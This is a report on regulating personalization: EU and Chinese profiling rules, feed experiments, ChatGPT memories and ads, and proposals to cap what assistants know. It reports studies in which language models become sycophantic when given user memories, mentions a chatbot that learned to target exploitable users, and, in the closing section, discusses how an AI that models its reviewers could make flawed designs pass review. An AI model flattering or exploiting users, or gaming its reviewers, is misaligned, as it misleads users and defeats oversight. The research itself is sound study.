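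China's *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services*, in force since March 2022, cover providers of any size. Article 17 requires them to offer either an option that doesn't use personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off, and to stop at once when a user switches it off. Providers must also let users choose or delete the labels that describe them. Deleting a label such as "mobile games" could help someone trying to stop playing, though a system that keeps the person's viewing history could presumably infer the same interest again.

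| Rule | In force | What it limits | Does the user have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 38 | 2023 | Profiling in the largest services' recommenders | Yes, to switch it off |
| DSA, Article 26(3) | 2023 for the largest platforms, 2024 for others | Ads based on profiling with sensitive data | No |
| DSA, Article 28(2) | Same | Ads based on profiling of minors | No |
| EU regulation 2024/900, Article 18 | October 2025 | Personal data in online political ads | No, because use requires consent |
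| China's provisions, Article 17 | March 2022 | Personal characteristics in recommendations | Yes, to switch them off |

### How platforms built the off switch

The largest platforms introduced their unprofiled feeds in the EU in the summer of 2023, but many were hard to find or unpleasant to use. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, sued Meta in September 2025 over the feeds on Facebook and Instagram. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports the group's objections that the unprofiled option was hard to reach, that the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them or moved to another section, and that the unprofiled version lacked some of the usual functions.

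The Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom on October 2, 2025, weeks before a Dutch election. It ordered Meta to remember each Dutch user's choice and to make the option directly accessible in the parts of the apps where it was not. The court found that having to choose repeatedly tires people out and infringes their autonomy. Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them for most users on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling, but about 4% had to wait until at least mid-March.

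Meta appealed, but by the hearing it no longer disputed in that appeal that it had broken the law. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal kept the penalty of €100,000 a day and doubled its maximum to €10 million, reached after 100 days of noncompliance. The court rejected a complaint that Instagram's iPhone app hid the choice behind a small downward arrow, reasoning that most people recognize that symbol as a menu. Meta took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in May 2026. The orders cover only the Netherlands. Fabbri notes that the European Commission, the EU's executive and the main enforcer of the DSA against large platforms, has not issued official guidance on how the choice should look.

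In its *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi) told the Belgian regulator that YouTube users could get unprofiled recommendations only by switching off their watch history and losing the record of what they had seen. The account setup screens offered to turn the history off and warned that this would make other Google products less tailored, but never mentioned that it was the way to get an unprofiled feed.

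EDRi also cites a European Commission study in which manipulative designs led vulnerable people to make choices inconsistent with their preferences 50.9% of the time, against 47.2% for average consumers. The gap is small, but it suggests that the people who most need limits on profiling would be slightly worse at finding a badly designed setting for turning it off.

Independent auditors check the largest platforms every year, but they may miss such problems. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined their reports and found that the auditors overlook how people experience the controls. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two services have different users.

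It is also unclear whether choosing an unprofiled feed stops a company from building a profile. Draft EU guidelines would forbid platforms from collecting or processing data for profiling while a person uses the unprofiled feed, and would require them to present both feed options equally. Meta objected that neither requirement appears in the DSA or in the EU's data protection law. If Meta is right, a company could keep learning about people while they use the unprofiled feed, then use all of that information in the profiled feed if they switch back.

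### How many people switch

Neither the platforms nor the Commission seems to have published how many people use the unprofiled feeds. In August 2025, two years after the duty took effect for the first platforms, the Commission was looking for a contractor to help it find out how often people switch, among other things.

Indirect evidence on how many people would opt out varies widely. In a survey of 6,217 people in six countries, about 20% said they would opt out of personalized recommendations. Usually fewer people opt out than say they would, especially when the setting is hard to find. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), which draws on documents from US lawsuits, reports that Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional feature reminding them to take a break. That feature is a different kind of control, used by a younger group, but the result shows how little an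 optional safeguard may achieve. TikTok's leaders at first required that new screen-time tools reduce usage by no more than 5%.

Letting users switch off profiling is a much weaker defense against manipulation than capping what the system can know about every user. Suppose a platform has 100 million users, of whom 2 million are exploitable. If 20% of the exploitable users switch to an unprofiled feed, 1.6 million remain in the profiled one, and if 1% switch, 1.98 million remain. The system can still tell the remaining exploitable users apart from everyone else, so exploiting them is as profitable per person as before. People who use a feed compulsively may also be among the least likely to switch profiling off.

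Making the unprofiled feed the default would reverse this, since people who never change their settings would stay under the cap. The Commission considered a similar step for its Digital Fairness Act, a November 2026 proposal that covers autoplay, endless scrolling and other features that can encourage compulsive use. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), it considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Under the proposal, companies would mostly just have to let users turn the features off. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported action on addictive design preferred that people opt in.

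Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for EDRi, fears a repeat of cookie banners, which annoyed people so much that critics used them as an argument against privacy law. Turning personalized feeds off by default avoids that problem because people who are content with the default don't have to do anything. The drawback is that people who like personalized feeds would have to turn them on, and some who would like them would never find out.

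### The end of political advertising on Google and Meta

The EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 10, 2025. By then, Google and Meta, the two largest sellers of online ads, had decided to stop carrying political ads in the EU. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop before the rules took effect, and Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025 that also covered ads about social issues. TikTok had banned political ads worldwide in 2019.

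The regulation allows political ads that use no personal data, so Google and Meta could have kept selling those. But every political ad, targeted or not, also needs a label and a notice stating who paid for it, how much, and which election it concerns. Google complained that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably at scale and that the EU lacked dependable data on local elections. Meta called the requirements unworkable. Their withdrawal therefore doesn't prove that political ads are worthless without targeting, and both companies might have stayed in the market if the regulation had only limited the use of personal data.

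The withdrawal removed both targeted and untargeted political ads from these services, including untargeted ones that a small party might have used to introduce itself. Article 18 does not cover unpaid political posts, which still reach people through profiled feeds. A campaign can therefore still benefit from profiling by writing posts that suit the recommender, though it can no longer buy a place in the feed from these companies.

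### What happens when personalization stops

The best evidence on unprofiled feeds comes from experiments that assigned people to them, because people who choose to opt out are unusual. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment conducted with Meta around the 2020 US election. For three months, randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users saw the newest posts first, while others kept the usual algorithm. The study included 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram, all of whom had consented.

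People with chronological feeds spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram, and saw more political posts on both. On Facebook, posts with insults and slurs fell by nearly half, but posts from untrustworthy sources rose by about two thirds, evidently because the algorithm had been limiting them. Despite these changes, there was no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or other main attitudes.

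Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made emergency changes around the election to reduce the spread of unreliable news. The algorithm in the comparison was therefore not quite the normal one, which might have looked worse beside the chronological feed. The study also lasted only three months, while many participants had already used the algorithm for years.

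A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests why switching off a feed's algorithm may change so little. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and shifted toward conservative positions on several current issues. Those who moved the other way did not show the opposite shift. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after leaving the algorithmic feed.

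A cap on what a system knows about a person may not undo the influence the system has already had. A chronological feed, for example, removes the recommender's current information about the user but keeps the list of followed accounts that earlier recommendations helped to build. Resetting that list, or showing people which accounts they found through recommendations, would partly undo the earlier influence.

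Comparing chronological feeds with algorithmic ones also shows what training for engagement selects. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) had 806 Twitter users rate posts from their algorithmic and chronological feeds in 2023. Among political posts, 62% of those chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. Showing people what holds their attention rather than what they would choose on reflection is at least close to exploiting a weakness, and the chronological feed did this less.

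All these experiments removed profiling and engagement ranking together, because a chronological feed uses neither. To separate their effects, researchers would need a third group with a feed that maximizes engagement without any personal data. A feed like this that showed everyone the posts most likely to anger an average person would satisfy Article 38, and it might be worse than either a personalized or a chronological feed.

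An experiment on Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company, comes closer to isolating the effect of personal data. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which researchers withheld personal data from the algorithm that recommends products on the app's home page for 555,800 randomly chosen customers. The algorithm concentrated its recommendations on fewer products. Clicks per recommendation fell by about three quarters, and purchases through the home page fell by about four fifths. The losses were largest for niche sellers and for the customers who stood to gain most from online shopping.

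| Trial | Participants | What changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook | 23,391 | Newest posts first for three months | A fifth less time; no significant change in main attitudes |
| Guess and colleagues, Instagram | 21,373 | Same | A tenth less time; no significant change in main attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Nearly 5,000 | Algorithm on or off for seven weeks | Turning it on shifted some views; turning it off did not shift them back |
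| Milli and colleagues, Twitter | 806 | Ratings of posts from both feeds | Angry political posts 62% with the algorithm, 52% without |
| Sun and colleagues, Alibaba | 555,800 | No personal data in home-page recommendations | Purchases through the home page down about four fifths |

The fall in home-page purchases at Alibaba is far larger than the fall in time spent on Facebook, probably because a chronological feed still shows posts from people the user chose, while a shop's home page without personal data shows a selection from a vast number of products that isn't based on anything about the customer. Customers could still search for what they wanted, so the fall in home-page purchases overstates what they lost overall. Some of the lost purchases may have been impulse buys that people would have regretted, but sales figures cannot show how many.

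### Watching who sees what

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues think that giving individuals more control is the wrong approach. Platforms infer so much about a person from data on similar people that the person's own settings control only a small part of the data that matter. Individuals also can't see many of the harms. A woman who is never shown an ad for a well-paid job cannot know that men are seeing it. Detecting the difference requires comparing what many people are shown, which only the platforms can currently do.

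Their alternative is to give a third party a "collective perspective", meaning continuing access to what a platform knows about a large, representative group of people and to the personalized content those people receive. The third party could then look for connections between the two, measure the harm and act on it. They argue that this is possible without sacrificing people's privacy.

Suppose such a body follows a panel of 10,000 people, of whom 200 are in financial distress, and a lender's ad reaches 12% of those in distress but 2% of the rest. About 24 of the 200 would see the ad, compared with 4 if it reached them at the same rate as everyone else. None of the 24 could discover this difference alone. A panel of 500 would include only about 10 people in distress, and one of them seeing the ad would prove nothing. Larger panels are therefore needed to detect targeting of rarer weaknesses.

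Unlike a cap on profiles, observation leaves useful personalization alone. It also covers cases that a cap misses, such as a weakness that people reveal in what they type. But it finds harm only after someone has suffered it, and the observers have to know which weaknesses to look for. They also need to know who is in debt or depressed, so the panel's records would be a tempting target. A link between a weakness and what people are shown doesn't prove exploitation, either. For example, people in debt may see more loan ads because they have been searching for loans.

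EU law already contains parts of this idea. Under Regulation 2024/900, anyone who uses personal data to target or deliver a political ad must disclose the groups targeted, the kinds of data used, the role of AI and the number of people reached. Researchers, journalists, election observers and civil society groups can request this information for free. The information describes the campaign rather than the individuals who saw the ad, so it would not by itself show that the ad had gone mostly to anxious people. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues want transparency that connects the campaign to the individuals who saw the ad.

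Legal limits on data use and outside monitoring could support each other. If the law forbids a platform to use certain data, a panel can check whether people who differ only in those data still receive different content. If they do, the platform is either breaking the rule or using a substitute for the forbidden data. A court examining the design of a menu or an auditor confirming that an option exists cannot detect either practice.

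### Rules on effect

Unlike the caps, the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that have certain effects, whatever information they use. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies if the system seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that distort behavior by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

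These bans cover some cases that a cap cannot. The ban on deceptive techniques could apply to a lie told to every user, such as the false booking confirmations, if the harm were serious enough. The second ban also covers poverty, which the DSA's list of sensitive data leaves out. But violations are hard to prove, because an authority has to show what a person would have decided without the system and that the harm was significant. Mild manipulation of millions of people may never meet that standard in any single case. A rule on information is easier to check, because an authority only has to establish whether a company used the forbidden data.

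The Commission's recent action against feeds under the DSA has also been about effects. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission preliminarily found TikTok's addictive design in breach of the act in February 2026, and that TikTok called the finding entirely meritless. TikTok's parent company could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Similar findings against Meta followed in July (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). Fabbri notes that these findings listed highly personalized recommendations among the features that encourage compulsive use.

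On November 6, 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against the personalization of TikTok's "For You" feed. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more someone watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends, which can harm vulnerable adults and minors in particular. TikTok had offered a feed without profiling since 2023, but the Commission evidently did not consider this enough. TikTok can still contest the findings.

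This kind of enforcement lets the company choose a remedy. TikTok could stop using signs of distress to select videos, which would cap one kind of information. It could instead limit how many similar videos appear in a row, which would reduce the harm without limiting the information the system has about users. The second remedy works even if the system can infer distress from other data, but it protects people only from the pattern that regulators have noticed.

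According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposed Act would make all traders follow the DSA's bans on profiled ads for minors and on ads using sensitive data, and would ban manipulative design on any trader's website or app. It would also ban personalized prices that are reasonably likely to harm a minor or a vulnerable person. The proposal leaves out a general ban on personalized ads that exploit vulnerabilities, which the Commission's preferred option had included.

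The rule on prices would apply only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out, so they wouldn't be forced to investigate their customers' troubles. But this leaves a gap for automated systems, because a pricing model could learn that people with a certain shopping pattern accept high prices even if no one at the company knows that the pattern is a sign of debt. Limiting the data that goes into the model would still work, because it doesn't depend on what the trader knows. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal.

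## Assistants that remember their users

People often tell an assistant about their troubles directly, while a feed has to infer them from clicks. ChatGPT alone reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). An assistant can learn about its users from the current conversation, from notes on earlier conversations, and from clues in how they write.

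### What assistants store

The notes are called memories. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how they usually work. Each memory is a short statement, such as "The user is vegetarian." ChatGPT may write one after any message, while Claude writes them at the end of a session. When the user starts a new conversation, the software adds the memories to the instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Many products add the whole list, so the model may receive notes about the user's job and divorce along with a question about a rash.

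*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, most of them in the United States and Europe. The participants had obtained their data under EU law and donated it. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without a request from the user. The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed a few requests. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 95%, among 7,051 memory updates.

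Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label what the memories contained. It labeled 28% of them as containing personal data as EU law defines it, including names and facts about people's finances, and 7% as containing data that the law specially protects, most often about health. OpenAI's policy was not to store such information unless the user asked, yet 35% of participants had a health-related memory. These figures are rough, because human checkers agreed with GPT-4o's labels for personal data only 74% of the time.

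GPT-4o also found psychological insights in 52% of the memories, and the checkers agreed with these judgments 93% of the time. Most of the insights were about what the person wanted, and the rest were about plans, feelings or beliefs. One memory recorded that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little money and could not easily see their doctors. Ordinary memories can therefore contain the kind of cue that Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target.

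GPT-4o judged that 77% of the memories repeated or paraphrased what the user had written, 14% were reasonable inferences, and 9% had weak support or none. For example, a request for bands like Nirvana led to a memory that the user likes Nirvana.

### What people's wording reveals

An assistant without memories can still infer a lot about a user from text. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message in which a model detected a direct statement about the person's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Then they asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, to guess each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages.

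The model's guesses had F1 scores of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both wrong guesses and missed members of each group. Most of the information about country and gender was already present in the first 5% of a person's history.

The model's errors followed stereotypes. It tended to assume that users who discussed technical topics were men and that users who wrote fluent English were American. It mistook half of the women for men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Removing personal statements therefore leaves people who fit the stereotypes exposed and leads the system to treat others as someone they are not.

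Models can also infer more sensitive facts. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that a model's first guesses were right for 80.4% of demographic attributes and 74.6% of mental-health attributes in 240 invented conversations about mental health. Personality seems harder to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) compared models' guesses with questionnaire scores from 555 interviews and concluded that the models' ability was still limited.

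A manipulative system doesn't need to measure personality, though. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target users by their favorite color.

### Memory and flattery

Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, is the most studied way that personal information could make an assistant manipulative. It can manipulate people because they like to hear that they are right.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest the writer had done anything wrong. Each model answered without context, with a student's past conversations, and with a memory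 profile based on them.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

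The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which may explain part of their effect. But another experiment also found that condensed memories can do more harm than the conversations they came from. For *Recalling Too Well* (2026), Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then tested whether models gave the matching wrong answer to a later question. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly without any context.

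When GPT-5.2 received the full conversation, it switched to the user's mistaken view on 5.7% of moral questions. With three commercial memory systems, the rate was 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2%. On science questions, the rate never exceeded 4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% in the worst case.

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the step that turns a conversation into memories, which tends to keep the user's mistaken belief and drop the assistant's correction. When the user admitted the mistake, the worst system's sycophancy rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Including the assistant's side of the conversation in the memories, or storing a summary, also reduced sycophancy substantially.

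This result is a problem for any cap based on the amount of information. On the moral questions, the worst system added an average of only 47 tokens (words or parts of words). By the data-processing inequality, its memories cannot reveal more about the user than the conversation they came from. Shortening an assistant's memory could therefore increase flattery if it keeps the user's opinions and drops the rest.

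In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages to suit invented people and sent them to 14 models. Because agreement isn't always a fault, they counted it only where the reply should have challenged the user. Adding the profile of the person each message was written for raised this inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so noise that gives an assistant the wrong profile might reduce inappropriate agreement.

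Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on especially difficult cases. Memories from an unrelated part of the user's life distorted the median model's replies in 53% of cases, and the median model deferred to the user's stored beliefs or traits in 98%. These rates do not measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that caused them and counted a case as a failure if any one of three replies failed. GPT-5.2 did best, with rates of 4% and 59%.

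None of these experiments measured the effect on users or trained a model on ratings from the people in the profiles. They show what models do with personal information before a company trains them to please those people.

### What ChatGPT's advertisements use

Advertising gives a company another reason to use what people tell its assistant. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past responses to ads. If users turn personalization off, OpenAI matches ads only to the current chat. Users can also control whether ads draw on their past chats and memories.

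In August, Teixeira (2026) reported in a Brazilian newspaper article, *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização*, that ChatGPT's new ads used people's history. Later that month, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that the ads depended on the current conversation, not on past chats or memories. The two accounts may describe different countries or stages of the launch. OpenAI did not at first offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

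Even the current conversation can reveal a lot about a user. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model interprets what the user wants across several messages. Someone who spends ten minutes explaining why they need money by Friday has given the ad system more information than most browsing histories would.

Cox (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, reported that advertisers can also upload contact details to target particular people. OpenAI requires such a list to match at least 25,000 users, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Cox's findings, *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026). That minimum is 500 times the one in Google's Protected Audience, but a list of 25,000 people who have missed loan payments would still meet it.

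OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If so, ad revenue does not reward the assistant for manipulative replies. But a separate system chooses the ads by what OpenAI calls "expected relevance and outcomes", so that system combines personal information with a commercial reward.

### Five ways to cap an assistant

The restaurant example from the beginning of this report can show how different caps would work. Suppose the user writes: "My brother-in-law wants me to put my savings into his restaurant. He'd be so hurt if I said no. It's a good idea, isn't it?" The assistant's memories show that the user retires in four years, hates family quarrels and gives high ratings to replies that agree with them.

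| Cap | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|
| None | The message and all three memories |
| No memory | The message |
| Separate memories | The message and the retirement date |
| Coarse labels | The message, "aged 50 to 64" and "lives in a city" |
| Rewritten request | "What should someone check before investing savings in a relative's restaurant?" |
| Training without identity | The message and all three memories, but no link between them and ratings during training |

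Removing memory altogether stops an assistant from accumulating information over months, but it can still tell from the message that the user wants approval and fears hurting a relative. Such cues can affect how often models agree when they shouldn't. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests without profiles, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those whose writers seemed open to it. That gap is almost three times the average effect of adding a profile. Without memory, the assistant also doesn't know the retirement date, but it can ask when the user will need the money.

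With separate memories, the assistant receives only what it needs for the task. Here it would receive the retirement date from a financial memory, but not the dislike of quarrels from a family one. This makes it harder to combine facts from different parts of a person's life. However, software has to select the relevant memories, and a question about investing in a relative's business involves both money and family.

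Pulipaka and colleagues tested two ways to filter an assistant's memories. The first filter admitted only memories close in meaning to the user's question. At its strictest setting, the average rate of distortion by unrelated memories fell from 50% to 0%, and sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. The second filter used a language model to choose the memories. It reduced distortion to 31% and lost little of the benefit of helpful memories, but it hardly changed sycophancy, perhaps because a user's opinions on a topic are relevant to questions about it.

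Coarse labels would tell the assistant roughly how close the user is to retirement without giving it a life story. Nobody seems to have tested whether they reduce sycophancy. Their main weakness is that the assistant can combine them with clues in the user's message. Suppose 2% of all users are exploitable, but 4% of those with a certain label, and exploitable users are 3.75 times as likely as others to write in a certain way. For users with both the label and that way of writing, an exploitative reply breaks even if it gains 6.4 times as much from each exploitable user as it loses with each of the others. Without the label, it would have to gain 13 times as much. Coarse labels also leave out rare but important facts, such as an allergy.

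Rewriting a request removes clues about the user from the message itself. Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might store about a user and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test with 36 requests, human checkers judged that the rewritten versions kept their usefulness in 87% or 91% of cases, depending on how the researchers had prepared the model. People also try to reword requests by hand, but *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that they often fall short because the work is tedious.

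Rewriting could also remove the stylistic clues that Zaman and Garimella's filter left in place. In the restaurant example, the neutral version no longer asks for approval, so the assistant has less reason to give it. But rewriting doesn't hide the topic. Most people who ask how to quit cannabis presumably use it, so the share of exploitable people among them may still be high. The rewriting also has to happen on the user's device or with an independent company, or the assistant's owner will still have the original. Rewriting suits requests for information much better than conversations in which someone wants sympathy about their own life.

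An assistant trained without identity can still remember its users. The company removes profiles, memories and account numbers before it trains on ratings, so the assistant cannot use profiles to learn which replies please which kind of person. It can still learn this from users' messages, which is a serious gap because a few messages are enough to suggest someone's gender and country.

Pooled ratings seem to reward flattery only weakly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyzed three collections of human choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, often because agreement was appropriate. But the difference reached 23.4 points for mistaken moral claims in one collection, so pooling would not eliminate every form of flattery.

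This cap does little once the assistant is in use. In the restaurant example, the assistant can still read that the user likes agreement and act on it. The memory systems that Bensal and colleagues tested were separate products, so the models had presumably never been trained on ratings linked to those systems' memories. They still became sycophantic. Keeping identity out of training therefore works best together with a limit on which memories the finished assistant receives.

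### When protection needs personal information

The most serious objection to all these caps is that an assistant cannot protect someone if it cannot tell that they are a child, ill or in crisis. Suppose a person writes on Monday that they see no way forward, and on Thursday asks for help with a will. Without memory, the second request looks like ordinary paperwork. Or suppose someone who mentioned taking a blood thinner in March asks in June what to take for a headache. An assistant that has no record of the blood thinner might suggest aspirin, which is reasonable for many adults but could cause dangerous bleeding in this person.

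An assistant with a cap on what it knows about each user can still give some protections to everyone. A sentence warning people on blood thinners not to take aspirin takes other readers only a few seconds to read. But the assistant can't treat every adult like a child or every request for a will like an emergency. Caps are therefore most harmful where the right protection for a few people would seriously burden everyone else.

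OpenAI already uses inferences about its users to protect minors. It shows no ads to accounts that it identifies as belonging to people under 18, and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says this relies partly on age prediction. Such predictions can often be wrong without doing much harm if the response is mild. If 5% of users are minors, and a system detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults, about half of the people it flags will be adults. Withholding ads from those adults does no harm, but refusing to discuss their medicines might.

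Many people also want an assistant to remember them, so that they don't have to explain a disability or a bereavement again in every conversation. A cap would take that choice away from people who understand the risk. But *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 450-person experiment on an assistant that spoke for its user in a group chat. People trusted the assistant less, and were less willing to use it, when it had all their information than when it had none or only what they had agreed to share. Their main worry was that it might reveal something to others, so the result is little evidence of how people weigh continuity against manipulation. It does suggest that letting users decide what an assistant may remember would be popular.

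### Separating protection from reward

One reply to the objection is to let the system use personal information to protect users but keep that information out of anything that rewards the assistant. A separate safety monitor could read the user's full history and choose from a short list of actions, such as offering a crisis line, blocking ads or warning about a medicine. The company would not train the monitor on ratings, purchases or time spent. The assistant that writes ordinary replies would have a cap on how much it knows about the user.

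The monitor's decisions would also be sensitive information. Telling the assistant that a user is in "crisis mode" would label them as part of a group in which many people may be exploitable. Removing the label before training wouldn't be enough, because the user's distress is visible in the conversation they rate. The company would have to exclude the whole conversation from training on ratings and have experts judge the assistant's replies to people in distress instead.

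Excluding these conversations would also help protect vulnerable people whom the monitor misses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are exploitable, and the monitor flags 16 of them along with 49 others. Only 4 of the remaining 935 users are exploitable. To produce a net gain, an exploitative reply that works on all 4 must gain about 233 times as much from each of them as it loses with each of the others, up from 49 times before the exclusion. This calculation assumes that the assistant can't tell the 4 from the other 931.

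A reward can also shape an assistant outside formal training, because companies test several versions and release the one that users rate highest or return to most often. If one version happens to exploit people in crisis, their ratings could help get it released. The company would therefore need to exclude the same conversations from these comparisons.

The health information in ChatGPT's memories suggests that a written policy would not be enough to enforce the separation. The company could keep the monitor's records in a system that its training and advertising software has no permission to read, and log every access attempt for outside auditors to inspect. EU data protection law already limits companies' use of personal data for purposes other than the one they collected it for, so regulators there would have a basis for penalties.

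Auditors could also test the assistant's behavior by sending the same messages from accounts that differ only in a protected fact, such as a diagnosis, and checking that the replies differ only in approved ways. To test how the assistant learns, they could add to its training simulated users who reward harmful replies and whom the monitor flags as vulnerable, similar to the exploitable users in Williams and colleagues' study. If the separation works, a copy of the assistant trained with these users should be no more harmful to them than one trained without them. This second test would require the company's cooperation and would cover only the weaknesses the auditors thought to simulate.

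## Withholding knowledge of people from advanced AI

The caps described so far withhold facts about one person, such as a user's debts. A more radical proposal is to give a capable AI system little or no knowledge of how human minds work in general. A system that had never learned that people hate losses or trust confident speakers would have difficulty manipulating anyone.

The proposal comes from AI alignment research, which studies how to make advanced AI do what people want. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute urged researchers to put more effort into AI that works without "human models". The term covers whatever a system learns about how people think, behave and judge, including any model that predicts what they will approve of.

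### Approval as evidence

Suppose engineers ask an advanced AI system to design the mass transit system for a new city. They aren't sure the AI is safe, so they first run it on data from invented cities, some of them outlandish. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the engineers should trust the designs depends partly on whether the AI models people.

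If the system has learned only about transit, it has had little chance to aim for designs that merely look good, so a design that looks good probably is good. If it has also learned what people approve of, it may include some features to win approval. The reviewers can't easily detect this, because the system chose those features to appeal to their judgment. Its outputs share more mutual information with that judgment, which makes the review less independent. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject, so a high score reveals less about what the student knows.

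Withholding knowledge of people from an AI system could help reviewers catch flaws in its designs. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of good designs, and that they approve 10% of flawed designs from a system without a model of people but 80% from a system that knows how to make flaws look acceptable.

| System | Good designs per 100 | Good designs approved | Flawed designs approved | Share of approved designs that are good |
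|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human model | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Human model, no better at design | 50 | 45 | 40 | 53% |
| Human model, better at design | 80 | 72 | 16 | 82% |

The last row covers the case where knowing what passengers want leads to better designs. For its approved designs to be as trustworthy as those in the first row, about 89% of all the system's proposals would have to be good, and the review would then add almost nothing.

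Leaving out human models doesn't make the review fully independent. When reviewers reject a design, the engineers adjust it and try again, which gradually selects for designs that fool reviewers. If ten flawed versions each have an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its reviewers, because it acts less often.

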